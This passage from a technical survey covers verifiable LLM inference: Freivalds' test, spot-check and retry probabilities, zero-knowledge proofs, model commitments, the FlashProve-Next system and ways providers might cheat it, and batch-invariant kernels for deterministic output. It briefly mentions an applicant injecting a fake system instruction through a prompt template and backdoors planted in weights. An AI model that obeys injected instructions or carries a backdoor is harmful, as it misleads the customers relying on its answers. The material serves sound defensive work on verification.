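where s is the sum of the other terms in the row and doesn't depend on rⱼ. The only solution is rⱼ = −s/dᵢⱼ. The verifier draws rⱼ at random from p values, so the chance of hitting this one is 1/p. The test accepts only if every other row of Dr is zero as well, which can't make acceptance more likely. The soundness error is therefore at most 1/p, or about 4 × 10^−19 for p = 2⁶¹ − 1. If the verifier draws each entry of r from only two values, the same argument gives 1/2 for one test and 2^−k for k tests.

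The provider must fix C before it learns r. If it knew in advance that r would be (1, 3), it could put 46 and 49 in the second row of C instead of 43 and 50. The false matrix would pass because 46 × 1 + 49 × 3 and 43 × 1 + 50 × 3 both equal 193.

The argument above relies on (AB)r and A(Br) being exactly equal, but ordinary chips round intermediate results, so the order of operations can make the two differ. With three significant digits, for example, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because each addition rounds back to 1.00, while 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01.

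The effect is large at the size of a real model. Suppose n = 4096, the entries of AB lie between 1 and 2, and an honest provider returns C in bf16, where neighboring numbers in that range are 1/128 apart. Let r consist of random +1s and −1s. Even if the verifier's arithmetic is exact, the rounding errors in C make a typical entry of Cr differ from A(Br) by about 0.14, and the largest difference is about 0.5. An exact test would reject nearly every honest answer. If the verifier instead accepts differences of up to 0.7, honest answers nearly always pass, but so does a matrix in which the provider has changed one entry by 0.3, about a fifth of its value.

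With a tolerance τ, the soundness argument holds only for errors larger than τ. If one entry is wrong by d, the difference in its row is s + d or s − d, depending on the sign of rⱼ. Both can be within the tolerance only if |d| ≤ τ. An error larger than τ therefore passes each test at most half the time, but a smaller one may pass every time.

Mascagni, Ji and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, instead draw r from a Gaussian distribution and find that no pattern of faults is completely undetectable. They aim to catch faults in numerical computing, but a provider could still hide small changes among the rounding errors. Liang and colleagues avoid rounding in the proof by converting the weights and intermediate values to integers and calculating in a finite field. This makes the comparison exact, but the proof applies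 only to the integer copy of the model, so it doesn't cover the answers customers get if the provider serves them a bf16 version.

### Spot checks and retries

A verifier that can't check everything can check a random sample. If a fraction q of the items is bad, one random check misses with probability 1 − q, and k independent checks all miss with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of catching at least one bad item is therefore

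1 − (1 − q)^k.

Suppose a fraction q of items are bad and a checker tests k of them at random. The items may be separate outputs or steps within one run. If q = 1% and k = 300, the chance of catching at least one bad item is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This assumes that checking a bad item always exposes it. If each check misses a bad item half the time, q is in effect 0.5%, and the chance falls to 78%.

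The total number of items doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well for a million loan decisions as for 10,000. But they protect the lender much better than the applicant. If the company falsified only her score out of a million, 300 checks would have a 0.03% chance of including it. Walfish and Blumberg likewise note that auditing a small sample works only if incorrect outputs are fairly common.

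A 95% chance of detection is also much weaker if the provider can try again. If a false claim passes with probability ε, at least one of t independent attempts passes with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^t. With 300 checks, ε is about 4.9%, so a provider that faces no penalty for failure has a better than even chance of success within 14 attempts. Keeping the chance of any success in a million attempts below one in a million requires an ε of about 10^−12, which takes 2,750 checks.

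When the verifier asks its questions live, it sees every failed attempt and can drop the prover after the first. A non-interactive proof removes this protection. Such proofs usually rely on the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which replaces each random question with a hash of the statement and everything the prover has written so far. A cheating prover can change an irrelevant detail, compute a new hash and see whether the new questions are easier, all without the verifier noticing. A soundness error of 2^−40, about one in a trillion, would be ample in a live exchange, but with a non-interactive proof, a prover that makes a trillion attempts on its own computers would succeed about 60% of the time. Designers of non-interactive proofs therefore aim for something like 2^−128.

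Reducing the chance of missing an error to 2^−128 with plain spot checks would take 8,828 checks even if 1% of the items were bad, and vastly more if only one step in a long run were false. Cryptographic proofs avoid this by encoding the trace so that a single error changes almost all of the encoding. For example, the prover can treat a million values as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluate it at every point of a finite field with p = 2⁶¹ − 1. Two different such polynomials agree at fewer than a million points, so changing one value changes nearly the whole encoding. Comparing the two encodings at one random point then has a chance below 5 × 10^−13 of missing the change. The verifier has no correct trace to compare with, so it also needs a way to test whether the encoded values obey the rules of the computation, such as the sum-check protocol.

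### Secrecy and who can check

A scheme is zero knowledge if the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. The formal definition uses a simulator, an efficient algorithm that gets the statement but not the weights and produces messages that the verifier can't tell apart from the prover's. Since the verifier could run the simulator itself, it learns nothing about the weights from the prover's messages. The output itself may still reveal something about the weights, and a customer with many outputs may learn a good deal about the model. In *Pinocchio*, adding zero knowledge increased the time to generate a proof by only 0.1%.

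Zero knowledge protects the provider's secrets, but the provider can usually see the customer's prompt. Gennaro, Gentry and Parno's scheme instead hid the client's inputs and outputs from the worker.

Their scheme also has a designated verifier, since only someone with the secret key can check an answer. In *How to Delegate and Verify in Public*, Parno, Raykova and Vaikuntanathan describe a weakness this caused in several schemes, which they call the rejection problem. A worker that sees the client accept or reject enough answers can gradually learn about the secret key and eventually get false answers accepted. Hiding these decisions is difficult in business, because a client who rejects an answer will probably refuse to pay for it.

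If verification needs only public information, the worker can check for itself whether an answer will pass, so it learns nothing new from the verifier's decision. Parno, Raykova and Vaikuntanathan give the example of a clinic. A doctor does the computation-heavy setup for a data analysis once, lab assistants send patients' data to a cloud provider, and the patients check the results themselves. The patients still have to trust whoever did the setup. In systems like *Pinocchio*, that person chooses secret random numbers, and anyone who kept them could forge proofs.

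"Non-interactive" has two meanings in this literature. Gennaro, Gentry and Parno use it to mean that the client sends one message, which includes a specially encoded input, and the prover sends one back. More recent work usually uses it to mean that the prover sends a single message that anyone can check later. A scheme of the second kind that is also succinct, zero knowledge and knowledge sound is called a zk-SNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge).

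A zk-SNARK alone does not stop a developer from tuning a model to the auditor's test text and then giving a valid proof that the model performs well on it. Liang and colleagues therefore have the developer commit to the weights before the auditor reveals the text.

### What the verifier has to trust

Every scheme relies on some assumption, and the guarantee holds only as long as the assumption does.

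| The verifier relies on | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics alone | Freivalds' test over a finite field | The provider predicts the verifier's random choices |
| The hardness of a cryptographic problem | Hash commitments, zk-SNARKs | Someone finds a faster way to solve the problem |
| One honest party among several | Refereed delegation, in which a judge settles disputes between providers | All the providers collude or make the same mistake |
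| A chip maker | Attestation | Someone extracts a key or defeats the chip's physical protection |
| Statistics about honest behavior | Comparing outputs with a normal range | A provider cheats within that range |

A guarantee that rests on mathematics alone is the strongest kind, but customers of a hosted model can rarely get one. Any scheme that identifies the model by a short commitment depends on cryptography, even if it checks the arithmetic with Freivalds' test.

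Cryptographic assumptions also vary in strength. Decades of attacks have failed to produce a collision in SHA-256. *Pinocchio* depends on less familiar assumptions about certain algebraic groups. Parno, Howell and colleagues acknowledge that one of them belongs to a class that is hard to test, and that some assumptions in this class have turned out to be false. They cite a result by Gentry and Wichs suggesting that short non-interactive proofs of general statements probably can't avoid such assumptions.

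Using several providers is an older idea. SETI@home, a volunteer project that searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, sent each piece of work to at least two computers and accepted a result when enough of them, often just two, agreed. This works if errors are independent. Walfish and Blumberg warn that cloud providers often use the same hardware and software, so their machines may give the same wrong answer. Refereed delegation needs only one honest provider instead of a majority, but that provider still has to get the right answer.

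Statistical assumptions give the weakest protection against deliberate cheating. For example, Moonshot's threshold for tool calls reflects only how honest runs vary. A vendor that knew the test could use the full model for requests that looked like Moonshot's and a cheaper one for the rest. The threshold can't be used to derive a soundness error because it doesn't limit what a dishonest vendor can do.

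## Fixing what counts as the model, the input and the function

A hosted model with the right weights can still give a loan application the wrong score if the provider adds a line to the system prompt or drops half the application. A proof that y = f(m, x) rules this out only if m, x and f cover everything that can change the output, which for a production service includes many things.

| What to fix | How the output can change otherwise |
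|---|---|
| Weight bits and scales | A 4-bit weight of three steps means 0.15 with a scale of 0.05, but 0.18 with a scale of 0.06. |
| Tokenizer | Another version splits "creditworthiness" differently, so the model receives different token numbers. |
| Prompt template | If customers' text can produce the marker that opens a new turn, an applicant can write a fake system instruction into her application. |
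| Hidden system prompt | A line that caps the length of answers makes the model leave things out. |
| Hidden reasoning | The model may reach one conclusion after 200 tokens of reasoning and another after 5,000. |
| Sampling rule and seed | If three tokens have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, a top-p limit of 0.9 excludes the third, and the seed decides between the other two. |
| Output constraints | If the answer must be "approve" or "reject", the software blocks every other token, even if "unclear" has the largest logit. |
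| Stop rules | With "END" as a stop string, the word "SPENDING" cuts the answer off after "SP". |
| Tool results | A credit lookup that returns another person's record changes the score. |
| Earlier turns | If the software drops the first message, the income that the applicant gave there disappears with it. |

A hash of the weights covers only part of the first row. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) describe a prototype that publishes hashes of the weights and the scales, which they call necessary but not sufficient. A public registry would also have to record the normalization parameters, the tokenizer version, the rule for choosing tokens and the software version. Someone must also confirm that the registered weights belong to the model in the contract, because a commitment binds the provider to particular weights and not to a product name.

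*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) gives an unusually full specification. The model commitment covers the provider's standing choices: the weights and their formats, the tokenizer, the templates, the hidden prompts, the sampling rule and its secret key, and the rules for constraints and stopping. The public statement adds the request, the visible answer and the service's reported token counts. Hidden reasoning and the results of the provider's own tools stay secret, but the proof must show that the visible answer follows from them.

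The rules must also settle small ambiguities. A request without a list of tools and a request with an empty list get different encodings, since software may treat them differently. The tokenizer processes the template and the customer's text separately, and only the template can produce control markers, so the applicant's fake instruction remains ordinary text. A stop string takes effect at the first position where any listed string ends, even if the string spans two tokens.

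### Nonces and conversations

Suppose the lender sends the same application twice. The provider could return the first answer and its proof again without running the model, and the proof would still be valid because its statement is still true. To prevent this, the client puts a nonce, a random number used only once, in each request. The statement includes the nonce, so an old proof doesn't match a new request. In FlashProve-Next, the client's nonce has at least 128 bits and also affects the random noise used for sampling. The provider therefore can't make a new proof for the old text, because the sampling rule would usually pick different tokens with new noise.

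The provider adds its own 256-bit nonce. Otherwise, a customer could reuse one nonce in many slightly different requests and learn about the logits from how the answers changed under the same noise. Song rejects using a simple counter for the provider's nonce because customers could use it to work out how many requests other people were sending. However, a provider can try several nonces and keep the answer it likes best. Requiring it to commit to its nonce before seeing the customer's would prevent this.

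Conversations are harder because part of the history is hidden. Some services return the model's reasoning in encrypted form, and the client sends it back with the next message. The customer can't tell whether the provider then uses it, drops it or replaces it. FlashProve-Next links the turns with a chain of hashes. Leaving out some technical fields, the provider publishes this value after turn i:

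Sᵢ = H(model commitment, session, i, Sᵢ₋₁, H(xᵢ), H(yᵢ), H(hᵢ), rᵢ).

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the request and the answer, hᵢ is the hidden history that later turns will need, and rᵢ is a random string that keeps the history secret. The proof for the next turn shows, without revealing hᵢ, that the model received exactly this history. A client that checks each turn's proof has therefore checked the whole conversation. The provider sends Sᵢ with the answer, so yᵢ must exclude the fields the proof system adds. Otherwise Sᵢ would depend on its own hash.

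With such a chain, the 2026 bug that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning would have made proofs fail, unless the committed rules had included the deletion. The client also has to keep the latest Sᵢ, because otherwise it won't notice if the provider goes back to an earlier point in the conversation or continues from a different branch.

### The served model and the proved model

Hosted models usually calculate in floating point, but cryptographic proofs work in a finite field, where each rounding needs extra proof steps. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, estimate that proving one block of a language model for one token would take 33.87 hours in floating point, compared with 95.46 seconds in integers. Many systems therefore prove an integer version of the network. According to Song, one of them is FlashProve, the system in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for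 large language models* (2026).

*NanoZK* (2026) converts each value to an integer by multiplying it by a power of two and dropping the remaining fraction. Values between −1 and 1 keep 15 binary digits after the point, so 0.3 becomes 9,830/32,768, or about 0.29999. Scores that the model will turn into probabilities can be larger, so they keep only 11 digits. In this format, 0.3 becomes 614/2,048, or about 0.2998, and values much above 8 don't fit.

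Yoon and colleagues call the resulting difference the fidelity error and define it as

δ = E[d(M(x), M_Q(x))],

where M is the original model, M_Q is the integer version, d is some measure of the difference between two outputs, and the average runs over a chosen distribution of prompts. In tests on nine models, they found that intermediate values need more precision than weights. The worst damage sometimes came from lookup tables, which are precomputed lists of results that replace functions such as the exponential. In several large models, one table for inverse square roots caused much of the loss, and making only that table finer brought quality back close to the original.

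Lim and Yong measured the gap between integer and floating-point versions of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Their first integer version stored the values passed between layers in 12 bits and produced nonsense, although a proof that it was computed correctly could still have been valid. With about 24 bits for those values, the two versions had the same top token at about 85% of 334,705 positions in a standard test text. The integer version predicted the text almost as well, with a correct top token 49.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the floating-point version. But when both versions continued 16 short prompts by eight tokens, only 31% of the continuations were identical.

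Suppose the floating-point model gives the applicant 0.799 and the integer version gives her 0.802. A provider that honestly ran the floating-point model can't prove the 0.799 it sent. It could run the integer version afterwards and prove that run, but Lim and Yong point out that such a proof is no evidence that the floating-point run took place. It could instead serve the integer version to customers, which would remove the mismatch but requires fast integer software. In Lim and Yong's unoptimized prototype, one integer run of Llama-2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, took 13.5 hours.

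The failure can also leak information. Whether the two versions agree depends on hidden values, such as how close the two largest logits were, so a customer could learn about these values by seeing which requests get no proof. Song argues that even a failure rate of 2^−20, about one in a million, is too high for strict zero knowledge. After 2²⁰ requests, a customer has about a 63% chance of having seen at least one failure, and a simulator without the weights can't reproduce which requests fail. Rounding can also depend on other requests the chip is processing at the same time, so a failure might reveal something about another customer's prompt.

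### How FlashProve-Next works

FlashProve-Next, by the independent researcher Song, checks the floating-point run itself rather than the integer version. The provider serves the answer and records the intermediate values. A separate program then commits to this trace and produces the proof.

The model commitment combines a Merkle root of the weight bits on the provider's servers, a second Merkle root of the same weights in a form the proof can use, and a commitment to the hidden prompts and sampling key. A one-time setup proof shows that the two forms of the weights match. Editing the system prompt changes the model commitment, so customers can tell that something changed but not what.

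The provider also commits to a bound on the rounding error of each operation. For example, storing a number in bf16 can change it by at most 2^−8, or about 0.4%. The trace consists of blocks, such as single matrix multiplications. To check a block, the proof takes the recorded inputs and computes a reference output v̂ and an allowed error rᵢ for each entry. In an ordinary language model, the block passes if

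|v̂ᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ rᵢ for every i,

where vᵢ is the value the provider recorded. The next block starts from recorded values again, so rounding errors don't build up along the way.

The allowed error has to grow with the size of the terms a block adds, not the size of the result, so a single fixed tolerance would not work. If a block adds 1,000 and −999, a rounding error of 0.4% can shift each term by about 4, although the correct result is 1. The blocks also have to be small. When Song tried to bound the error over a whole layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the typical bound was about 10⁸⁷ times the layer's contribution, so almost any output would have passed.

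In tests on two small models, all 392,928 honest blocks stayed within their bounds, as did 1.85 million blocks from five models in a later test. But a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, broke the bounds. In two of the matrix multiplications that process the prompt, 2,268 of 3,024 rows exceeded their bounds, some by a factor of 31. Changing this setting and calculating the logits in 32 bits reduced throughput by 1 to 3%. If a provider's software breaks its committed bounds, honest proofs fail and the leak returns, but false claims don't become easier to prove.

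### Random checks and public thresholds

Checking every block would take too much computation, so the proof checks a random sample. A block's chance of selection is proportional to the computation it requires, as listed in a table in the model commitment. The provider can't change this table for individual requests. The proof samples separately from three groups: computation for the input, computation for the generated tokens, and the choices of tokens. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, generating the answer takes only about 5% of the computation. If all the blocks were in one group, a provider could generate the whole answer with a less demanding model and still leave about 95% of the computation correct. The proof checks output constraints at every token.

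One trick nearly defeated this approach. A matrix multiplied by zeros always gives zeros, so a block with all-zero inputs passes. Song found that a provider could skip half of the layers, record zeros for them and save 38% of the computation, while only 0.01% of it looked bad. The fix is to count a sampled block as bad if any of the steps that feed into it, up to three levels back, are bad. Song gives two figures for the share of computation that this rule would flag, 38% and 99%, and only the higher one would exceed the default threshold. (Skipping so many layers ruins the answers, so customers would probably notice anyway.)

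The public threshold σ limits the share of incorrect computation in each of the two computation groups, weighted by the compute each operation takes. A second public threshold, ρ, limits the share of generated tokens that break the sampling rule. Both are 0.5 by default, and a trace below both thresholds always passes. In every answer, a provider could therefore do just under half of the committed computation incorrectly or substitute just under half of the tokens.

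By the spot-check formula, k samples all miss a bad share σ with probability (1 − σ)^k. Because a dishonest provider can retry a non-interactive proof in private, Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the lifetime of the service and wants the total chance of a false proof to stay below 2^−40. Half of this allowance goes to sampling errors, which gives

2⁶⁴ × (1 − σ)^k ≤ 2^−41.

At σ = 0.5 this requires 105 samples. Stricter thresholds need many more:

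| Threshold (σ = ρ) | Samples per group | Total samples | Approximate proving cost, relative to the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Song defends the default by arguing that the usual ways of cutting costs affect most of the computation. Rounding the weights to 4 bits made 68% of the computation bad, and using a smaller model made 82% bad, even without counting earlier steps. A provider that mixed two models to stay below the threshold would have to keep both in memory and could save at most half the cost. That is still a large saving for a big provider, so a customer who suspects deliberate cheating has good reason to ask for a threshold of 0.1.

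### Measured costs and stated limits

Song produced a full 315-sample proof for Qwen3-0.6B on a consumer graphics card. The run had 152 tokens, including 116 of hidden reasoning and 10 of visible answer. Inference took 3.84 seconds and the proof took 3,878 seconds, about 1,009 times as long. The proof was 150 megabytes and took 12 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. The one-time setup proof took about an hour. This version traced bad inputs back one level instead of three.

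A newer version took 570 seconds in total, about 103 times as long as inference, and produced a proof of about 8 megabytes. Part of the improvement came from a faster chip and a smaller sample of 153. That sample is enough for a soundness error of 2^−20 if an outsider supplies the random seed after the provider has committed to the trace. Song has not yet proved that the newer version is zero knowledge. The largest model with a complete response proof is Qwen3-4B, but that test used only six samples, far too few for a useful guarantee.

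In both Qwen3-0.6B tests, checking the proof took longer than running the model, although the checking was done on slower hardware. For a model this small, the main benefit of a proof is that the weights stay secret. Proving every answer would also take a great deal of computing, so Song suggests proving about 1% of them, which would take roughly as much computing as serving all the answers. Recording the intermediate values slowed Qwen3-4B by 1–13%.

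Song is designed to leave serving unchanged, but the provider has to adopt a special sampling rule. The first version of this rule omits the top-k limit that Qwen3 normally uses and doesn't let customers choose their own temperature. Song also doesn't cover text from other models, such as the summaries that some providers show in place of the full reasoning.

Song explicitly lists several forms of cheating as non-goals. A provider could choose among nonces, change a few tokens, or exploit the way the checks work. For example, in an 80-layer model, it could set the prompt's intermediate values to zero above the sixth layer. Song estimates that this would save about 70% of the computation for the prompt, while only about 4% might count as bad. The effect on the quality of the answers is unknown.

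With long prompts, a provider can save computation in a subtler way. When a model generates a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, and many of these weights are tiny. Ignoring the tokens with the smallest weights changes the result by less than the allowed rounding error. In Song's tests with 32,768 tokens, this could save 52 to 55% of the computation, or 33 to 37% if the provider also had to record one extra number for each part of the calculation. These are upper limits because the tests assumed that the provider already knew which tokens to ignore. Song proposes that providers publish the possible saving for each prompt length.

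### What a perfect statement leaves out

Even a proof that covered every item in the checklist and allowed no bad computation would take the input as given. The applicant could have sent a forged payslip, or the lender could have altered her application before passing it on. If she received the statement and the proof, she could detect the lender's change by comparing the input with her own copy, but the proof would not reveal the forged payslip.

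Tool results have the same weakness. FlashProve-Next makes the provider commit to the result of a tool call before the random checks, so the provider can't change it afterwards. But the provider could have made up the credit record, or the credit bureau could have made a mistake. A signature from the bureau would show that the record came from the bureau, but not that it was true.

The answer itself can also be wrong. Song explicitly excludes backdoors, which are hidden behaviors planted in the weights. If the committed model had a backdoor that raised the score of any application containing a certain phrase, the proof would confirm that the provider had calculated the inflated score correctly.

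## Why repeated runs differ and how to make them agree

The rounding that complicates Freivalds' test also makes repeated runs of a model differ. In float32, the standard 32-bit number format, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0, while 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) gives 1. Neighboring float32 numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so 1 + 10⁸ rounds back to 10⁸. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, so the result depends on how the terms are grouped. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, although the exact sum was zero.

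### From a sum to a different text

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms. Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have a hundred or more cores that work at the same time. A kernel, a program that carries out one operation on a GPU, often splits a long sum among several cores and then adds up the partial results. Programmers call this a reduction. With four terms, two cores compute (a + b) + (c + d), while a single core computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results may differ in their last digits.

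The difference passes through the model's layers and slightly changes the logits. This usually doesn't change the text, because the top token's logit is well above the others. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the two highest logits at 2.6 million positions in texts from three small models. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model. But the gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions, and below 0.001 at about one in 10,000.

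*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a near-tie. At the 280th token of an answer, one logit came out as 24.5 instead of 24.625, which reversed the order of the top two tokens. These values are adjacent in bf16, so the smallest possible change in the logit was enough to change the text.

Near-ties are rare, but long answers contain many tokens. If each token has a probability p of changing, an answer of L tokens contains at least one change with probability 1 − (1 − p)^L, the same formula as for spot checks. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, running a model in bf16 on a different type of GPU typically shifted the gap between the top two logits by 0.063. Roughly 0.6% of positions have a smaller gap than that, and the shift favors the second token about half the time, so p is about 0.3%. A 500-token answer would then change with a probability of nearly 80%.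 Cooper and colleagues' own estimates of this kind were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates. More precise arithmetic reduces p only in proportion to the error, so a tenfold smaller error makes p ten times smaller but never zero.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then again in simulated traffic. The two versions of an answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but had almost nothing in common after the first differing token.

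### Other people's requests

The order in which a GPU adds numbers during a forward pass almost never depends on which core finishes first. Many engineers used to blame differences between runs on cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but Horace He and others at Thinking Machines showed in September 2025 that this explanation is mostly wrong for inference. When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, it got identical bits every time.

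The main cause is batching. A server processes many users' requests together because a GPU can handle a batch in little more time than a single request. Batch size changes from moment to moment, and kernels split their sums differently for different sizes. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two cores. With one request, the kernel splits the sum between the cores to keep both busy, but with four, each core computes whole sums. The same request is therefore summed as (a + b) + (c + d) at a quiet time and ((a + b) + c) + d at a busy one. The server would repeat its results if it received the same set of requests again, but a customer controls only their own request.

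To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with greedy sampling and answers of 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

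A fixed sampling seed would not have helped, because greedy sampling makes no random choices. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) note in *The Token Not Taken* that customers of a hosted service usually can't use a seed to remove differences caused by batching. A seed also doesn't stop a web page or database from changing between runs. Differences between runs matter most for agents, because one changed token can lead to a different action. When Qi and colleagues changed the other requests in the batch, 2 of 188 test requests produced a different tool call.

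Thinking Machines' account has exceptions. Qi and colleagues found that, on an H100, the default attention kernel from NVIDIA's cuDNN library gave varying results even when a single request ran alone. These included the logit that came out as 24.5 instead of 24.625. Turning that kernel off made the runs identical, but a provider still needs to test on its own hardware whether its software is deterministic.

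### Batch-invariant kernels

To make repeated runs agree, Thinking Machines wrote kernels that add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. On a single GPU, only three kinds of operation in a forward pass need this change, because the others don't add up many numbers.

The simplest is normalization, which rescales the values for each token. One core does the whole sum for a token, even if other cores are idle. For matrix multiplication, the kernel always divides the work the same way. This made it about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library in the company's tests, though Gond and colleagues later measured a loss of up to 63% on their GPU.

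Attention, which lets each token draw on the tokens before it, is harder to make batch-invariant. Its sums grow with the length of the text, so a kernel has to split them to be fast. Ordinary kernels choose the number of pieces according to how many cores are free, so they might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces, here at 256 tokens, which gives three full pieces and a last one of 232. The boundaries stay in the same place regardless of the other requests.

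With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the kernels also slow inference. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-parameter model. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, or 112% longer. An improved attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds. That is 61.5% more time than standard vLLM, which is the figure people usually quote, and a 38% loss of throughput.

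LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown for SGLang. Deterministic runs took 34.35% longer on average across six measurements, which ranged from 24% to 46%. The tests used much longer texts and different hardware, so better software may not explain all of the improvement. SGLang's version also gives repeatable results at temperatures above 0 if the user supplies a seed. At first it didn't support mixture-of-experts models or models split across more than two GPUs. GPUs that share a model have to add up their partial results, and the order of that sum can also change.

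Later measurements were less favorable. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode reduced throughput by up to 74% on large models. The slower kernels also slow down every request in the batch. In Gond and colleagues' tests, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests, but 415 if even one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer.

### Keeping the fast kernels

Batch invariance is a stricter condition than repeatable answers require. Let Fₙ(X)ᵢ be the result that a kernel gives the request in slot i of a batch X with n slots. A batch-invariant kernel satisfies

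Fₙ(X)ᵢ = Fₘ(X′)ⱼ

whenever the two slots hold the same request, for any batch sizes n and m. Most standard kernels satisfy this condition when n = m, a weaker property that Gond and colleagues call position invariance. If the software keeps the batch size fixed, it can therefore use the standard kernels and still get the same result for each request.

Two 2026 systems, CoRun and BlockLock, do this in different ways. Both have to handle two stages of inference, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes all the tokens of a prompt at once. During decode, it generates one token at a time for each request in the batch.

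CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, does prefill separately for each request, so other prompts can't affect it. During decode it always uses the same number of slots, 256 in their tests, and fills the empty ones with dummy tokens. Each request also keeps its own random numbers when it moves to another slot. On three large models, its throughput was 15–324% higher than with vLLM's batch-invariant kernels. In one example, a decode step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun. CoRun works badly when traffic is light. With a single active request, padding to more than 64 slots made it slower than batch-invariant kernels.

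Zhao and colleagues prove by induction that CoRun's answers don't depend on other requests. Running the prompt alone always gives the same starting state. If two runs are in the same state before a token, the fixed batch size gives them the same logits and the same random numbers give them the same token, so they are also in the same state after it. The proof assumes that every kernel is position-invariant. Their test of the complete system used only 32 prompts per model and at most 8 tokens per answer. Comparing so few tokens would have missed the differences in the Feynman answers, which began at the 103rd token. But the test also compared the log probabilities of the chosen tokens, and these matched exactly.

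Qi and colleagues' BlockLock lets several prompts share a prefill. It pads each prompt to one of a few standard widths and keeps the number of requests in the batch constant, so the contents and lengths of the other prompts don't affect a prompt's output. BlockLock gave identical texts in every comparison, compared with 52.59% for ordinary batching. It took 5.4–6.9% longer than standard vLLM and 0.5–0.8% longer than ordinary padded batching in PyTorch.

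These figures come from batches of four requests with 64 output tokens each. They don't cover a busy server, which would also need to keep the batch size constant as requests come and go. Padding can also add a lot of time. For one group of code-editing requests, BlockLock took 43.5% longer than ordinary batching.

### Running fast and checking afterwards

LLM-42, from Gond and colleagues, generates tokens with ordinary kernels and changing batch sizes, then corrects the few that come out differently. After generating 32 tokens, for example, it runs them through the same model again in a single pass with a fixed shape. If this pass produces the same 32 tokens, the software sends them to the user. If the first difference is at the 20th token, it keeps the first 19, replaces the 20th with the one from the checking pass, discards the rest and continues from there. It also replaces the stored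 intermediate values with those from the checking pass, since small differences in them could change later tokens.

Checking is much faster per token than generating, because the model can process known tokens in parallel. Longer windows make checking faster still but waste more work when a token changes. LLM-42 had to regenerate 6.8% of tokens with 32-token windows and 46% with 256-token windows, so it checks short windows from several requests together.

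LLM-42's main advantage is that it adds overhead only for requests that need repeatable answers. In the example with 11 requests, one of them deterministic, it produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 for SGLang's batch-invariant mode. Its relative speed is less clear when every request must be repeatable. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. Zhao and colleagues, who used up to 256 simultaneous requests, found it slower than both CoRun and batch-invariant kernels.

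### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. When two experts' scores are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks. The token then goes through different weights, so the effect can be far larger than the rounding difference.

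Zhao and colleagues found some evidence of this when they tested LLM-42 on Qwen3 models. The software discarded 45.41% of the quickly generated tokens from a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, compared with 24.25% from an ordinary model of similar size. They consider changes in routing a plausible explanation for the difference, but they compared only one pair of models and didn't record which experts the router picked.

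Making the arithmetic repeatable also makes these choices repeatable. The Qwen3-235B model in the Feynman experiment is a mixture-of-experts model, and batch-invariant kernels made all of its answers identical. But some systems limit how many tokens each expert can process in a batch and drop the excess, so another customer's tokens could take the last places at an expert. Batch-invariant arithmetic alone would not solve this problem, which Qi and colleagues mention as future work.

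### Image models

Image models can give different images for the same prompt and seed when the batch size changes, though users often assume they won't. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on three types of GPU. When they repeated a run exactly, with the same batch, every image was identical to the last bit. When they generated an image alone and then in a batch, usually of eight, most models gave a different image every time.

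The size of the effect varied greatly with the model and number format. Conde and colleagues used a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. Over 100 prompts in bf16, FLUX 3 Klein scored 0.999, so its changes were practically invisible. Emu3.5 scored about 0.60 and Janus-Pro about 0.40. These two generate an image as a sequence of tokens, so an early change can probably spread as it does in text. HiDream-O1 gave identical images in bf16 and in an 8-bit integer format, but its score fell to 0.686 in fp8.

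Most, but not all, of the changed images were as good as the originals. In one case, Qwen-Image drew a scoreboard with the right digits when it ran alone but with wrong or garbled digits in a batch. Switching between two types of GPU also changed all 100 of Janus-Pro's images, by about as much as batching did.

### Different GPUs

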